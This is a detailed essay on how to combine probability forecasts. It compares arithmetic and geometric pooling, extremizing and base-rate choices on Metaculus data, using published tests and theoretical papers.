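Suppose, for example, that ten people forecast an event. Two said 50% before some decisive news, and the other eight said 5% after it. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean is 14.0% and the geometric mean of odds is 8.7%. With Metaculus's weights, the two old forecasts get only 6% of the total weight, and the two means fall to 7.7% and 5.9%. Weighting the arithmetic mean brings it closer to 5% than switching to the geometric mean of odds does, and weighting also shrinks the gap between the two methods from 5.3 percentage points to 1.8.

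In this example, the geometric mean does better partly because it handles out-of-date answers better. This matters less when all the forecasts are recent, as in a survey that everyone completes in the same week. Out-of-date answers explain only part of the geometric mean of odds' lead in the real data, because it kept most of that lead after weighting.

Simon M also scored the Metaculus Prediction, a forecast from a model that adjusted each person's answers and gave more weight to people with good track records. It scored better than every rule in the table, with a Brier score of 0.110 and a log score of 0.359. Simon M concluded that weighting forecasts by the forecaster's quality works better than weighting them by recency, which works better than not weighting them.

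The evidence for putting quality first is weak. The Metaculus Prediction's scores cover only 722 questions, and the other 125 may have been harder or easier than average. Simon M later added that the model had been doing worse on recent questions. Metaculus reports that on questions resolved in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction had a Brier score of 0.107, against 0.108 for the ordinary community prediction. Metaculus deprecated the model in November 2024.

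Recency can also distort comparisons between skilled forecasters and the crowd. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* compares the community prediction with the forecasts of small groups with strong track records. A commenter pointed out that if the best forecasters update less often than the crowd, their outdated forecasts could account for the whole difference. They suggested comparing the groups only at times when many people had recently updated.

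### Why the geometric mean of probabilities came first

The plain geometric mean of probabilities performed best in the table, but its probabilities for "yes" and "no" don't add up to 100%. Sevilla objected to it for that reason, and Simon M replied that the inconsistency was useful here because Metaculus forecasters were themselves biased.

Metaculus forecasters expected "yes" more often than it happened. Many Metaculus questions are about whether an interesting event will happen, often one people are already talking about, and such events tend to be less likely than the talk suggests. A rule that lowers every forecast a little would correct for this.

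The geometric mean of probabilities is lower than the geometric mean of odds whenever forecasters disagree. For forecasts of 50% and 90%, the geometric mean of odds gives 75% and the geometric mean of probabilities gives 67%. The difference is much smaller when both forecasts are low. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, the geometric mean of odds gives 3.24% and the geometric mean of probabilities gives 3.16%.

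Sevilla checked the explanation on about 860 resolved questions by taking the geometric mean of everyone's probability of "no" and subtracting it from 100%. If the rule were good at combining information, this should have made little difference, but the rule did clearly worse than when it was applied to the probabilities of "yes".

For forecasts of 1% and 30%, the geometric mean of probabilities puts the event at 5.5% when applied to "yes" and at 16.8% when applied to "no", while the geometric mean of odds gives 6.2% either way. The lower estimates from applying it to "yes" happened to help on Metaculus, where forecasters overestimated the chance of events, but they would increase the error on a site where forecasters underestimate it.

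Sevilla at first suggested using the geometric mean of probabilities for communities with a known bias towards "yes", but called it a hack and expected that better corrections existed. Sevilla withdrew the suggestion after the rule no longer beat the geometric mean of odds in a later rerun. The note on the withdrawal includes no scores or explanation for the change. One plausible reason is that the bias had shrunk, since lowering every forecast only helps while the forecasts are too high.

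The same bias may have favored the geometric mean of odds over the arithmetic mean of probabilities. Most Metaculus questions resolve no, so most pooled forecasts were probably below 50%, where the geometric mean of odds usually gives the lower forecast. If the individual forecasts were too high, a lower pooled forecast would score better even if the method were no better at combining what people knew.

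A separate score for the questions where the crowd leaned towards "yes" would test this. On those questions the geometric mean of odds usually gives the higher answer, so a bias towards "yes" would hurt its score. If it still scored better on them, the bias could not explain its advantage. The published scores don't separate these questions from the rest.

### The latest 330 questions

A rerun later in 2021 used recency weights throughout and covered 856 questions, with separate scores for the latest 330. On these newer questions, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.090, the median 0.091 and the arithmetic mean 0.094. Their log scores were 0.290, 0.294 and 0.310.

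All three rules scored much better on the newer questions than on the full set, where the geometric mean of odds scored 0.116. The newer questions may have been easier, or the forecasters may have improved. Simon M thought the community had been clearly underconfident before 2020 and had since become better calibrated.

The lead over the arithmetic mean narrowed on the newer questions in Brier score but hardly changed in log score. Calculated from the published averages, the Brier gap was about 0.007 on the older 526 questions and 0.004 on the newer ones, while the log score gap went from about 0.022 to 0.020. The two scores differ most near 0% and 100%, so an advantage that remains mainly in the log score probably comes from confident forecasts.

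The median improved more relative to the geometric mean of odds, trailing it by 0.005 in Brier score on the full set but only 0.001 on the newer questions. A comparison of running averages also found the two rules almost level over roughly the last 200 questions. These results give Metaculus little reason to replace its weighted median, which is also easier to explain to users.

The rerun also tested a suggestion to fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0% and 100%, to each question's forecasts and use the curve's median or mean. On the newer questions, the fitted median had a Brier score of 0.091 and the fitted mean 0.095, so neither improved on the geometric mean of odds.

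### Limits of the test

The script reports averages without standard errors, so it doesn't show how much of each gap could be luck. A rough estimate is possible. Let a be the arithmetic mean's forecast, g the geometric mean's, and r the outcome (1 or 0). The difference between their Brier penalties on one question is

(a − r)² − (g − r)² = (a − g)(a + g − 2r).

Only r is uncertain, so if the event has probability p, the difference has a standard deviation of 2|a − g|√(p(1 − p)). If the two averages typically lie seven percentage points apart and √(p(1 − p)) is about 0.34, which roughly fits the scores in the table, the standard deviation is about 0.05 per question and 0.0016 for the average over 847 questions.

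On those assumptions, the gap of 0.006 is nearly four times what chance would typically produce. For the latest 330 questions, chance would typically produce a gap of about 0.0026, so the gap of 0.004 is only about one and a half times as large and could well be luck. Both gaps are weaker evidence than they appear, because the calculation treats the questions as independent. Metaculus often asks several questions about closely related events, and one surprise can make the forecasts on all of them worse.

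The script also scores each question only once, using the last stored set of forecasts, and a crowd's accuracy depends heavily on when it is measured. In the discussion of *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, a commenter calculated a Brier score of 0.126 for the community prediction over the whole life of the questions, up to March 2023. Metaculus's track record page, which by default scores forecasts at resolution, showed 0.092. The difference, 0.034, is more than four times the largest Brier gap between the two means in Simon M's test.

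Comparing the methods late in a question's life probably makes recency weighting look better than it would earlier. When a question has just opened, all its forecasts are recent, so the weights have little to correct. By the end, some people have followed the news and others have not looked at the question for months. In the tournament data, the arithmetic mean also lost the most information at this stage. The methods may therefore rank differently for forecasts made years before an event.

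The range of possible answers was also narrow. According to *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?*, the site at that time accepted forecasts only in whole percentage points and no higher than 99%. The histograms match those limits, so the test had no forecasts below 1% that could drag down the geometric mean of odds.

The average scores cover all 847 questions, including many on which forecasters largely agreed and every rule gave nearly the same answer. One reader of Simon M's results suggested repeating the test only on questions with wide disagreement, and expected the median and the geometric mean to do even better there. That test would be more relevant to forecasts of catastrophe, which often differ by orders of magnitude, but nobody appears to have published it.

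### Forecasting which rule would win

Simon M also created a series of Metaculus questions about how the rules would perform in future. One question, apparently from that series, was *Will mean log-odds outperform mean probability for the next 100 questions?* Thirteen people answered, and the community prediction was 64%.

If the geometric mean of odds had a true advantage of 0.004 in Brier score, and the two averages again differed by about seven percentage points, chance would typically shift the difference in scores by about 0.005 over 100 questions. The geometric mean would then win about four times in five. The more cautious forecast of 64% suggests that the forecasters expected a smaller advantage, although thirteen people is a small crowd for Metaculus.

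Metaculus lists the question as closed but not yet resolved. Nobody appears to have published a full repeat of Simon M's comparison on questions resolved since 2021.

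## Does the geometric mean win only because its answers are more extreme?

The geometric mean of odds wins largely because its answers are more extreme, at least on Metaculus. When Jaime Sevilla extremized both averages (pushed them towards 0% or 100%), each by the factor that suited it best, the geometric mean kept about a quarter of its lead on the log score and less than that on the Brier score. An arithmetic mean with the right push would therefore have done almost as well. But the right push is hard to know in advance, and for rare events even its direction depends on a base rate that forecasters may not know.

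### The objection

Alex Mennen, who defends the arithmetic mean in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, argued to Sevilla that the geometric mean of odds always gives more extreme answers than the arithmetic mean of probabilities. Because the crowds in the tests were underconfident, Mennen argued, any rule with more extreme answers would have scored better. The geometric mean's record would then show only that those crowds' forecasts needed to be more extreme.

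Mennen drew two predictions from this. If each average is extremized by its own best factor, the geometric mean should no longer outperform the arithmetic mean. And the plain geometric mean should not outperform an arithmetic mean extremized just enough to make the two equally extreme on average.

The geometric mean of odds is not always more extreme than the arithmetic mean of probabilities. It is more extreme when different forecasts all lie on the same side of 50%, and for any two different forecasts except pairs such as 10% and 90%, where both averages are 50%. With three or more forecasts on both sides of 50%, it can be less extreme. For 99.9%, 5% and 5%, the geometric mean is 58% and the arithmetic mean is 37%, which is further from 50%. This can also happen with less extreme forecasts. For 90%, 20% and 20%, the geometric mean is 45% and the arithmetic mean is 43%.

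These exceptions occur only when a confident forecaster is on the opposite side of 50% from the majority, so Mennen's premise holds when everyone thinks an event is unlikely, as in most forecasts of catastrophe.

### Extremizing both averages

Sevilla tested the first prediction on 899 resolved Metaculus questions by finding the extremizing factor that gave each average roughly its best log score. With recency weights, this factor was 1.55 for the geometric mean of odds and 1.60 for the arithmetic mean. After extremizing, the geometric mean had a Brier score of 0.111 and a log score of 0.350, compared with 0.112 and 0.355 for the arithmetic mean.

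| Score | Geometric mean's lead, no extremizing | Lead with both extremized | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, recency-weighted | 0.006 | 0.001 | 17% |
| Log, recency-weighted | 0.022 | 0.005 | 23% |
| Brier, equal weights | 0.008 | 0.001 | 13% |
| Log, equal weights | 0.029 | 0.008 | 28% |

The published scores have only three decimals, so when they show a Brier lead of 0.001, the true lead could be anything from almost zero to almost 0.002. In an earlier run, which tried factors from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.05, the two averages had the same best Brier score and the geometric mean led only on the log score. Sevilla took this as a sign that averaging log odds helps only when some of the forecasts are extreme, since the log score is the one that separates 1% from 0.1%.

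Nobody appears to have published a test of Mennen's second prediction, but the extremized arithmetic mean clearly beat the plain geometric mean, which scored 0.116 and 0.370. On these questions, someone already using the arithmetic mean would have gained more by extremizing it than by switching to the geometric mean.

Sevilla fitted both factors to the same questions used to score the averages. This helped both averages, so the comparison between them is reasonably fair, but the scores overstate how well either would do on new questions.

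In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem by fitting each rule to nine-tenths of their data and scoring it on the rest. They pooled three machine-learning models' forecasts of which of about a million home loans would default and which of about 73,000 used cars were defective. An extremized average of log odds had log scores of 0.2329 on the loans and 0.2928 on the cars. A weighted arithmetic mean, adjusted with a fitted curve that can extremize it, scored 0.2359 and 0.2953.

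That looks bad for Mennen's first prediction. But the weighted arithmetic mean without the curve scored 0.2330 and 0.2932, nearly level with the log odds rule. The curve did the damage, and averaging probabilities cost almost nothing. (Three algorithms trained on the same data probably disagree less than people do, which would also keep the averages close.)

### Why a crowd's average can be too timid

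Mennen treats the underconfidence as a fact about those particular crowds. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives two reasons to expect crowds to be underconfident in general, and only one of them affects the two averages differently.

One reason is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, so random errors pull the arithmetic mean towards 50%. This pull does not affect the median or, arguably, the average of the log odds.

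The other reason is that sensible forecasters allow for what they don't know. Someone who has seen a small part of the evidence should stay fairly close to 50%, but a crowd may together have seen most of it. Suppose ten people start at 50%, each finds a different piece of independent evidence, and each arrives at 60%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 1.5, so all ten together support a probability of about 98%. The arithmetic mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds are all 60%.

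Baron and colleagues suggest that the median can, in principle, help tell these distortions apart, because only one of them affects it. If the mean needs to be made more extreme by a larger amount than the median does, the difference is a sign that the ends of the probability scale are limiting forecasters' errors.

So the geometric mean's answers are more extreme partly because they correct a distortion that the arithmetic mean introduces. That is a better reason for using it than that it happens to suit an underconfident crowd. It also differs from the arithmetic mean only when forecasters disagree. If two forecasters both say 20%, the geometric mean is 20%. If one says 2% and the other 38%, it is 10%. Extremizing the arithmetic mean by 1.6 gives 9.8% in both cases.

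Eric Neyman, who has worked on the theory of extremizing, strongly suspects that forecasts that vary less need less extremizing, since people who agree probably know many of the same things. If that is right, a rule that extremizes more when people disagree has an advantage over one that extremizes by a fixed amount. The small lead that the geometric mean retained in Sevilla's test is consistent with this but too small to prove it.

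Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, prove that even when every forecaster is calibrated, any weighted average of their differing forecasts lies too close to the base rate, the overall frequency of such events. They explain that well-informed forecasters move far from the base rate, up on some questions and down on others, so their calibrated forecasts vary a lot. An average never varies more than its most variable member, so it cannot behave like a forecast based on everyone's information. They argue that the median and other measures of the middle have the same shortcoming.

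This proof also weakens an otherwise attractive reply to Mennen. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated an event whose probability starts at 50% and moves randomly until the outcome is settled. Each forecaster sees the probability at a random moment, without knowing how late it is. All the forecasters are calibrated, and those who look later know everything the earlier ones knew. Averaging log odds scored better than averaging probabilities over a wide range of settings, because extreme forecasts tend to come from the forecasters who looked last. Mennen accepted that the geometric mean did better here for compelling reasons.

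The commenter also said that extremizing would make no sense in this model, because the forecasters' information overlaps as much as possible. But Satopää and Ungar's proof covers these forecasters too, so the arithmetic mean of their forecasts must be underconfident. The commenter reported no result for an extremized arithmetic mean, and without one the simulation cannot show that the geometric mean won for any reason other than its more extreme answers.

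### A factor from theory

Anyone who fits the factor to past questions risks fitting it to luck. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, derive one without any forecasting data. They imagine a contest in which someone picks a pooling rule and an adversary then decides what each expert knows, so as to make the rule perform as badly as possible. Their rule averages the k forecasts and moves the result away from the prior, the estimate that everyone would give without special information:

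pooled forecast = average + (d − 1) × (average − prior),

d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2) / (k² − k − 1).

The factor d is 1.29 for two experts, 1.42 for three, 1.53 for five and 1.62 for ten, and it approaches √3 (about 1.73) in large groups. In one example, economic growth has averaged 3% a year, and three models predict 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%. The average prediction is 1.3%, well below the 3% prior, and the rule lowers it further, to 0.6%.

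They judge a rule by how much it reduces squared error compared with the prior, as a share of the reduction someone could achieve if they knew all the experts' evidence. With two experts, trusting one at random guarantees 50% of that reduction, averaging guarantees 71%, and extremizing the average guarantees 76%. With seven experts, the guarantees are 14%, 25% and 31%.

The guarantees for averaging and extremizing assume diminishing returns, meaning roughly that an expert's evidence must add less the more one already knows. Without some such condition, no rule can have any guarantee. Suppose two people each see the result of a different fair coin toss, and the question is whether the results match. Each can only say 50%. Together they know the answer, but nobody could work it out from their two forecasts.

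The factor stops at √3 because it is a compromise between two cases the rule has to handle. If all the experts have the same evidence, the best factor is 1. If each has a separate piece of evidence and the pieces add up, the best factor equals the number of experts.

The theorem concerns quantities such as growth rates and doesn't apply neatly to probabilities. For example, with a prior of 5%, an average of 1% and a factor of 1.73, the formula gives a probability of about −2%. Sevilla avoided this by applying the formula to log odds, which the proof doesn't cover. Neyman also told Sevilla that it is unclear what the "prior" means for a set of forecasting questions, that squared error may not be the best measure of accuracy, and that the factor should ultimately come from data.

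It nevertheless worked well on the 899 questions. With 50% as the prior, the theoretical factor gave a Brier score of 0.111 and a log score of 0.351, practically the same as the scores from the best factor Sevilla could find using the known answers. For a typical crowd of 78 people the formula gives 1.72, so the factor's exact size doesn't seem to matter much in this range.

### Will the crowd stay underconfident?

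Even an extremizing factor derived from theory can suit only past crowds of forecasters. Sevilla became less favorable to extremizing after Simon M's test with a factor of 2.5 went badly, then more favorable again after trying a smaller factor at Neyman's suggestion and finding that 1.5 performed best.

Simon M thought this was the wrong lesson. By Metaculus's own measure, the community had been 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% underconfident since, so a factor fitted to the whole record mostly corrects for the earlier underconfidence. Simon M added that some factor will always improve past scores unless the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, and advised against extremizing the community prediction in future. Satopää and colleagues had similarly warned about overfitting in their paper on information diversity.

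Simon M also saw less reason to extremize when forecasters can see one another's answers, as they usually can on Metaculus, and still less when the forecasts come from a betting market. People who can see the crowd's forecast have already taken in some of what the others know.

Sevilla replied that a community's confidence probably changes slowly, so the last 100 questions should be a fair guide to the next 100. Extremizing by a factor of 1.5 had also helped on the latest 330 questions. Sevilla gave about a 70% chance that an extremized geometric mean would beat the plain one over the next 100 questions.

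Simon M then ran a rolling test that used no hindsight, choosing the factor that had worked best on the previous 100 questions and applying it to new ones. Over roughly the last 200 questions, the extremized geometric mean, the plain one and the median were almost tied. The extremized version was slightly ahead, but Simon M didn't think the lead justified 70% and offered to bet at those odds.

The rolling test left out the arithmetic mean, so it doesn't directly address Mennen's objection. Simon M's figures allow another check. If the geometric mean led only because the crowd was underconfident, its lead should have shrunk as the crowd improved. On the newest questions in the 2021 rerun, its lead over the arithmetic mean had shrunk on the Brier score but had barely changed on the log score. The log score result is harder to explain by fading underconfidence.

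### When a pooled forecast should be less extreme

According to Lichtendahl and colleagues, whether to move an average forecast back towards the base rate, which they call anti-extremizing, depends on how much information the forecasters share. Each forecast already includes the base rate, so the average gives it too much weight, and extremizing removes the excess. But if the forecasters also rely on the same evidence, the average counts that evidence more than once, and correcting for this moves the average back towards the base rate.

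A version of their loan example shows both effects. Two analysts estimate the chance that the next borrower will default. Before seeing any loans, they consider every default rate equally likely. One analyst sees two defaults and says 75%. The other sees one default and one repayment and says 50%. The arithmetic mean is 62.5%, and the geometric mean of odds is 63.4%.

If the analysts looked at four different loans, together they saw three defaults and one repayment, and the right answer is 67%. If they had one loan in common, it must have been a default, because the first analyst saw only defaults. Together they then saw two defaults and one repayment, and the right answer is 60%. So the geometric mean is closer when the analysts saw different loans, and the arithmetic mean when they shared one.

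In the tests on home loans and used cars, the most accurate rule made the average more extreme about 80% of the time and less extreme otherwise. For human forecasters, Lichtendahl and colleagues cite Tetlock and Gardner's finding that extremizing does little for teams of superforecasters, who are good at sharing what they know.

### Rare events and the base rate

Most of the extremizing in these studies moves forecasts away from 50%. Satopää and Ungar show why this can go wrong. Suppose it rains on 20% of days in some region, and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. Extremizing away from 50% would lower the forecast, but it should go up, because the forecasters evidently have some reason to think rain is more likely than usual.

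Mennen gives a starker example with two experts who have independent evidence and both say 25%. If they started from 50%, each found evidence against the event, and their combined forecast should be 10%. If they started from 10%, each found evidence for it, and their combined forecast should be 50%.

The choice of reference point mattered on Metaculus too. About 36% of the questions resolved yes, and when Sevilla used that figure instead of 50%, the scores improved from 0.111 to 0.106 and from 0.351 to 0.340, the best of any rule in the test. The change improved the Brier score as much as extremizing the geometric mean had. Sevilla knew the 36% only in hindsight, although the rate seems to have been fairly stable over time.

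For rare events the reference point can outweigh everything else. If O is the pooled odds and B is the odds at the base rate, extremizing by a factor d gives odds of

O^d / B^(d−1).

At a base rate of 50%, B is 1 and the formula reduces to ordinary extremizing. The table shows the effect of a factor of 1.5 on a pooled forecast of 1%.

| Base rate | A pooled forecast of 1% becomes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
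| 10% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 3.1% |
| 0.01% | 9.2% |

With a base rate of 0.1%, a forecast of 1% means the forecasters found evidence for the event, so combining their evidence raises the figure to about 3%. With 50% as the reference point, the same forecast falls to 0.1%, about a thirtieth of the other result. For an event that has never happened, there may be no agreed base rate to settle which result is right.

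In reply to Sevilla, one commenter suggested two substitutes for the missing base rate. The first was an earlier crowd forecast on the same question. The second was to ask people with calibration training but no special knowledge of the subject to answer without much research, then extremize the experts' forecast away from those people's answers. Both substitutes rely on somebody's judgment, and Sevilla knew of no test of either.

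Extremizing also makes the choice between the two averages matter more when probabilities are small. Applying the same factor to both averages raises the ratio between their odds to the power of that factor, whatever the base rate. Sevilla's best factors for the two averages differ slightly but have much the same effect. On an ordinary question with forecasts of 40% and 20%, they turn the arithmetic mean into 20.5% and the geometric mean into 20.0%, so the two rules score almost the same. With forecasts of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, the extremized arithmetic mean is 0.54% and the extremized geometric mean is 0.08%. Extremizing increases the ratio between the two means from 3.6 to more than six.

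## What must be true of the forecasters for each average to be right?

The arithmetic mean of probabilities is exactly right when one forecaster has the correct probability and we have no evidence about which one. The geometric mean of odds is exactly right in stranger cases, such as when two forecasters have separate evidence and each moves their log odds twice as far as their evidence warrants. When forecasters have separate evidence and report it accurately, both averages are usually wrong. The forecasts can look the same in all these cases, so the dispute over the two averages is largely about why forecasters disagree.

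### One forecaster is right, but nobody knows which

Alex Mennen's main argument for averaging probabilities uses a mixture model, which assumes that exactly one of the stated probabilities is right and we do not know which. In the version in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, one expert has taken all the available information into account, the others have nothing useful to add, and we can't tell the experts apart. If the forecasts are 10% and 1%, each has an even chance of being the right one, and the probability of the event is

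(1/2 × 10%) + (1/2 × 1%) = 5.5%.

If one of two experts is right, and each is equally likely to be, the rules of probability give the arithmetic mean of their probabilities. If one expert is more likely than the other to be right, the same calculation gives a weighted mean.

Tammet and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no question about "Cambridge", which could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, and the chance of a yes is 30% for one city and 80% for the other, the overall chance is 55%. The geometric mean of odds differs from that by only two percentage points.

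The geometric mean's error matters more for rare events. If exactly one of the forecasts 10%, 1% and 0.1% is right, and each is equally likely to be, the correct probability is 3.7%. Reporting the geometric mean of 1.0% instead would worsen the expected log score by 0.021, which is about how far the arithmetic mean trailed on Metaculus.

The mixture model applies only if you can't tell from the forecasts who is right. One commenter on Mennen's post imagined ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say 1 in 100 million and one says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket seem worth buying. But anyone who knows how lotteries work can see which forecaster is wrong, so the model doesn't apply.

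Another commenter kept the numbers but changed the question to the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine people consider only the sequence's length and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus, and says 1 in 10. Here we should trust the tenth person. The geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million in both cases, which is much better than the arithmetic mean for the lottery but far worse for the virus.

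### Separate evidence

In the mixture model, only one expert knows anything useful. If two experts have separate evidence, the right answer can lie outside the range of their forecasts, where no average can reach it. Let o₁ and o₂ be the experts' odds, and B the odds they both started from. The combined odds are

o₁ × o₂ / B.

Each expert's odds already include the starting odds, so the product includes them twice, and dividing by B removes one copy. For Mennen's two experts who both move from 50% to 25%, the formula gives odds of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, which is the 10% from earlier, while both averages are 25%. In a commenter's example, three experts start from even odds and arrive at odds of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Their combined evidence gives odds of 1/24, or 4%, although the lowest individual forecast is 20%.

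The formula holds only if both experts are calibrated and started from the same probability. Their evidence must also be independent given the outcome, meaning that once we know whether the event happens, knowing one expert's evidence doesn't help us predict the other's.

A commenter tested that last condition with an urn example. Two people start out thinking that a ball from the urn has a 50% chance of being black. Each then draws a large sample, about a quarter of it black. Both now say 25%, and the right answer is 25%, not 10%. Mennen replied that the samples aren't independent evidence in the required sense, because each person could expect the other's sample to have roughly the same share of black balls as their own.

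With evidence like this, averaging works fairly well. Suppose two people consider every share of black balls equally likely, and each draws eight balls, putting each one back. One draws no black balls and gives the next ball a 10% chance of being black. The other draws four black balls and says 50%. Together they have drawn four black balls in sixteen, which supports a forecast of 28%. The arithmetic mean is 30% and the geometric mean of odds is 25%, while multiplying the odds would give 10%.

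Pettigrew and Weisberg study people who report how likely they think each possible share of black balls is, as well as a forecast for the next draw. Pooling their opinions about the urn geometrically has the same effect as averaging their samples. In the urn example, it is as if someone had drawn two black balls in eight, so the next ball has a 30% chance of being black. This is exactly the arithmetic mean of the forecasts for the next ball. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that geometric pooling of opinions about the urn always gives this mean when the samples are the same size and the shared starting opinion follows a Beta distribution, as it does in this example.

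Averaging the samples wastes half the evidence, since sixteen draws count as eight. Multiplying the opinions uses all of it, but counts some evidence twice if the same people pool more than once. Suppose one person tosses a coin and gets heads, then tails, while another gets tails twice, and they pool after each round. If they multiply, they end up with the opinion of someone who saw two heads in six tosses, though they saw one head in four. Geometric pooling keeps the share of heads at one in four, which is a reason to prefer it for people who repeatedly read and absorb one another's opinions.

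Tammet and colleagues also found a case in which the geometric mean of odds is exactly right for a yes-or-no question. Two experts start from 50% and have independent evidence, but each doubles the log odds that the evidence justifies, so an expert whose evidence justifies odds of 4 reports odds of 16. Averaging the log odds halves each expert's figure and adds the halves, which corrects the exaggeration and combines the evidence. If both experts report odds of 16, the geometric mean is 16, which is also the product of the justified odds, 4 × 4.

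They simulated these situations and measured how far each rule's expected log score fell short of the best possible. The table shows their results, converted to the log-score scale used elsewhere in this comparison.

| How the two forecasts arise | Exactly right rule | Loss from the arithmetic mean | Loss from the geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two cases applies, and nobody knows which | Arithmetic mean | 0 | 0.001 |
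| Independent evidence, accurate reports, starting point of 50% | Product of the odds | 0.062 | 0.049 |
| Independent evidence, doubled log odds, starting point of 50% | Geometric mean of odds | 0.010 | 0 |

When experts accurately report independent evidence, the geometric mean does better than the arithmetic mean by 0.013, but it still loses 0.049 because it doesn't add up the evidence. Extremizing can recover that loss if the experts share no evidence. If each expert sees one shared and one private piece of evidence, the best extremizing factor in the simulation is only 1.2, and it still leaves a loss of about 0.03 because the right correction varies from case to case.

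### A game in which 50% and 50% make 100%

The philosopher Toby Ord described a game in which even multiplying the odds fails. A dealer shuffles a Jack, a Queen and a King and gives one card each to A, B and C. The highest card wins. A and B each look at their own card and privately state the probability that C will win. Both say 50%.

A player with the King would have said 0%, so neither A nor B has it. C must have it and is certain to win, but any average of the two forecasts is 50%. Multiplying the odds and correcting for C's initial chance of one in three gives 67%, which is also wrong, because the players' cards are not independent evidence.

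A's answer alone raises C's chance from 33% to 50%, and B's answer then raises it to 100%. The second answer adds more than the first, which violates the condition of diminishing returns behind Neyman and Roughgarden's extremizing factor. Sevilla thinks real forecasting questions often meet this condition and that the game is unlike ordinary forecasting.

That may be so, but Ord's general point doesn't depend on how common such games are. Two people who know nothing about a coin toss would also both say 50%, and they would be right. A formula whose only inputs are the two probabilities can't give 50% for the coin toss and 100% for the game.

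### Pooling before or after new evidence

Some defenders of the geometric mean argue that a pooling rule should be externally Bayesian, which means that pooling the forecasts and then updating the result on new evidence gives the same answer as updating each forecast and then pooling. Albert Madansky introduced the idea in the 1960s in RAND's *Externally Bayesian Groups*, which required a group's decisions to look to an outsider like those of one person who follows Bayes' rule.

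Suppose one person gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. Both then see evidence that they consider nine times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. Bayes' rule multiplies each person's odds by nine, so their forecasts become 50% and 8.3%.

| Order | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Update each forecast, then pool | 23.2% | 29.2% |
| Pool, then update the result | 23.2% | 34.4% |

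The geometric mean of odds gives the same result whether people update on shared evidence before or after pooling, because multiplying everyone's odds by nine also multiplies their geometric mean by nine. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) points out that this holds for a weighted version only if the weights add up to 1. Ordinary extremizing by a factor of 1.5 makes them add up to 1.5, so the same evidence multiplies the pooled odds by 27 if people update first, but by 9 if they pool first.

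In 1984 the statistician Christian Genest published a theorem about which rules have the property. *LLM-Prior* (2025), a paper on pooling prior beliefs, summarizes it as showing that only logarithmic pooling does. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, call logarithmic pooling arguably the most natural such rule but say it is not the only one. For yes-or-no questions they are right, because the median of an odd number of forecasts also has the property. Multiplying everyone's odds by the same number leaves the same person in the middle. Singling out the geometric mean therefore takes further assumptions.

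The property also covers only evidence that everyone receives. If only the person at 10% sees the new evidence in the example, the geometric mean of the odds rises threefold instead of ninefold. Multiplying the odds handles private evidence correctly, but it counts public evidence twice. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) concludes that the choice between geometric pooling and multiplying depends on whether people's information is shared or private. It defends the arithmetic mean only as a procedure, not as a way to reach well-founded beliefs. If the mixture model's assumptions ever hold, it is a clear exception to that verdict.

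Mennen considers external Bayesianity undesirable in a rule that always treats experts equally. If the experts disagreed about how likely the new evidence was, seeing it should change how much we trust each of them.

In the same example, suppose the evidence had a 90% chance of appearing if the event was coming and a 10% chance otherwise. The person at 10% should then have given the evidence an 18% chance of appearing, and the person at 1% should have given it 10.8%. Because the person at 10% predicted the evidence better, their weight under the mixture model rises from 50% to 62.5%. The weighted arithmetic mean of the updated forecasts, 50% and 8.3%, is 34.4%. Pooling first gives the same result, so the arithmetic mean passes the test once the weights change. With the new weights, the geometric mean of odds gives 28.9%, which no longer matches its earlier 23.2%.

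Sevilla objected that we learn nothing new about the experts by pooling their forecasts. Mennen answered that we do learn about them from the evidence they update on. Mennen's answer is stronger, because people who disagree about an event will usually also disagree about how likely they are to see evidence for it. External Bayesianity is therefore a good argument for the geometric mean only if trust in the forecasters should stay fixed as evidence comes in.

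### Probabilities that should add up to 100%

Mennen's main argument against averaging log odds is that it can give probabilities that don't add up to 1. For example, exactly one of three events, A, B and C, must happen, and three experts disagree about which is most likely.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Expert 3 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
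| Arithmetic mean | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 32.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% |

The geometric means add up to 97.4%. The rule also gives "A or B" a probability of 67.5%, although it gives A and B separately 32.5% each. The arithmetic mean avoids this problem because the averages add up whenever every expert's probabilities do.

One commenter replied that the probabilities have to add up to 100% only because we know that exactly one of the events must happen. We can account for this extra information by rescaling the three results, which gives one third each.

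Mennen replied by pointing to the earlier problem with rescaling. A's probability would be 32.5% if we asked the experts only about A, and 33.3% if we also asked about B and C. Asking the extra questions can raise the pooled probability of A but never lower it, and if we know that in advance, we should raise our estimate before asking.

A defender can respond that the extra answers sometimes contain important evidence. Neyman and Roughgarden, in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, give an example with three possible outcomes. One expert gives them probabilities of 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98%, nearly ruling out outcome 1. The other swaps the first two numbers, nearly ruling out outcome 2. If both experts are calibrated, outcome 3 should arguably get nearly all of the probability. Geometric pooling over the three outcomes gives it 94.6%, while the arithmetic mean gives it about 50%.

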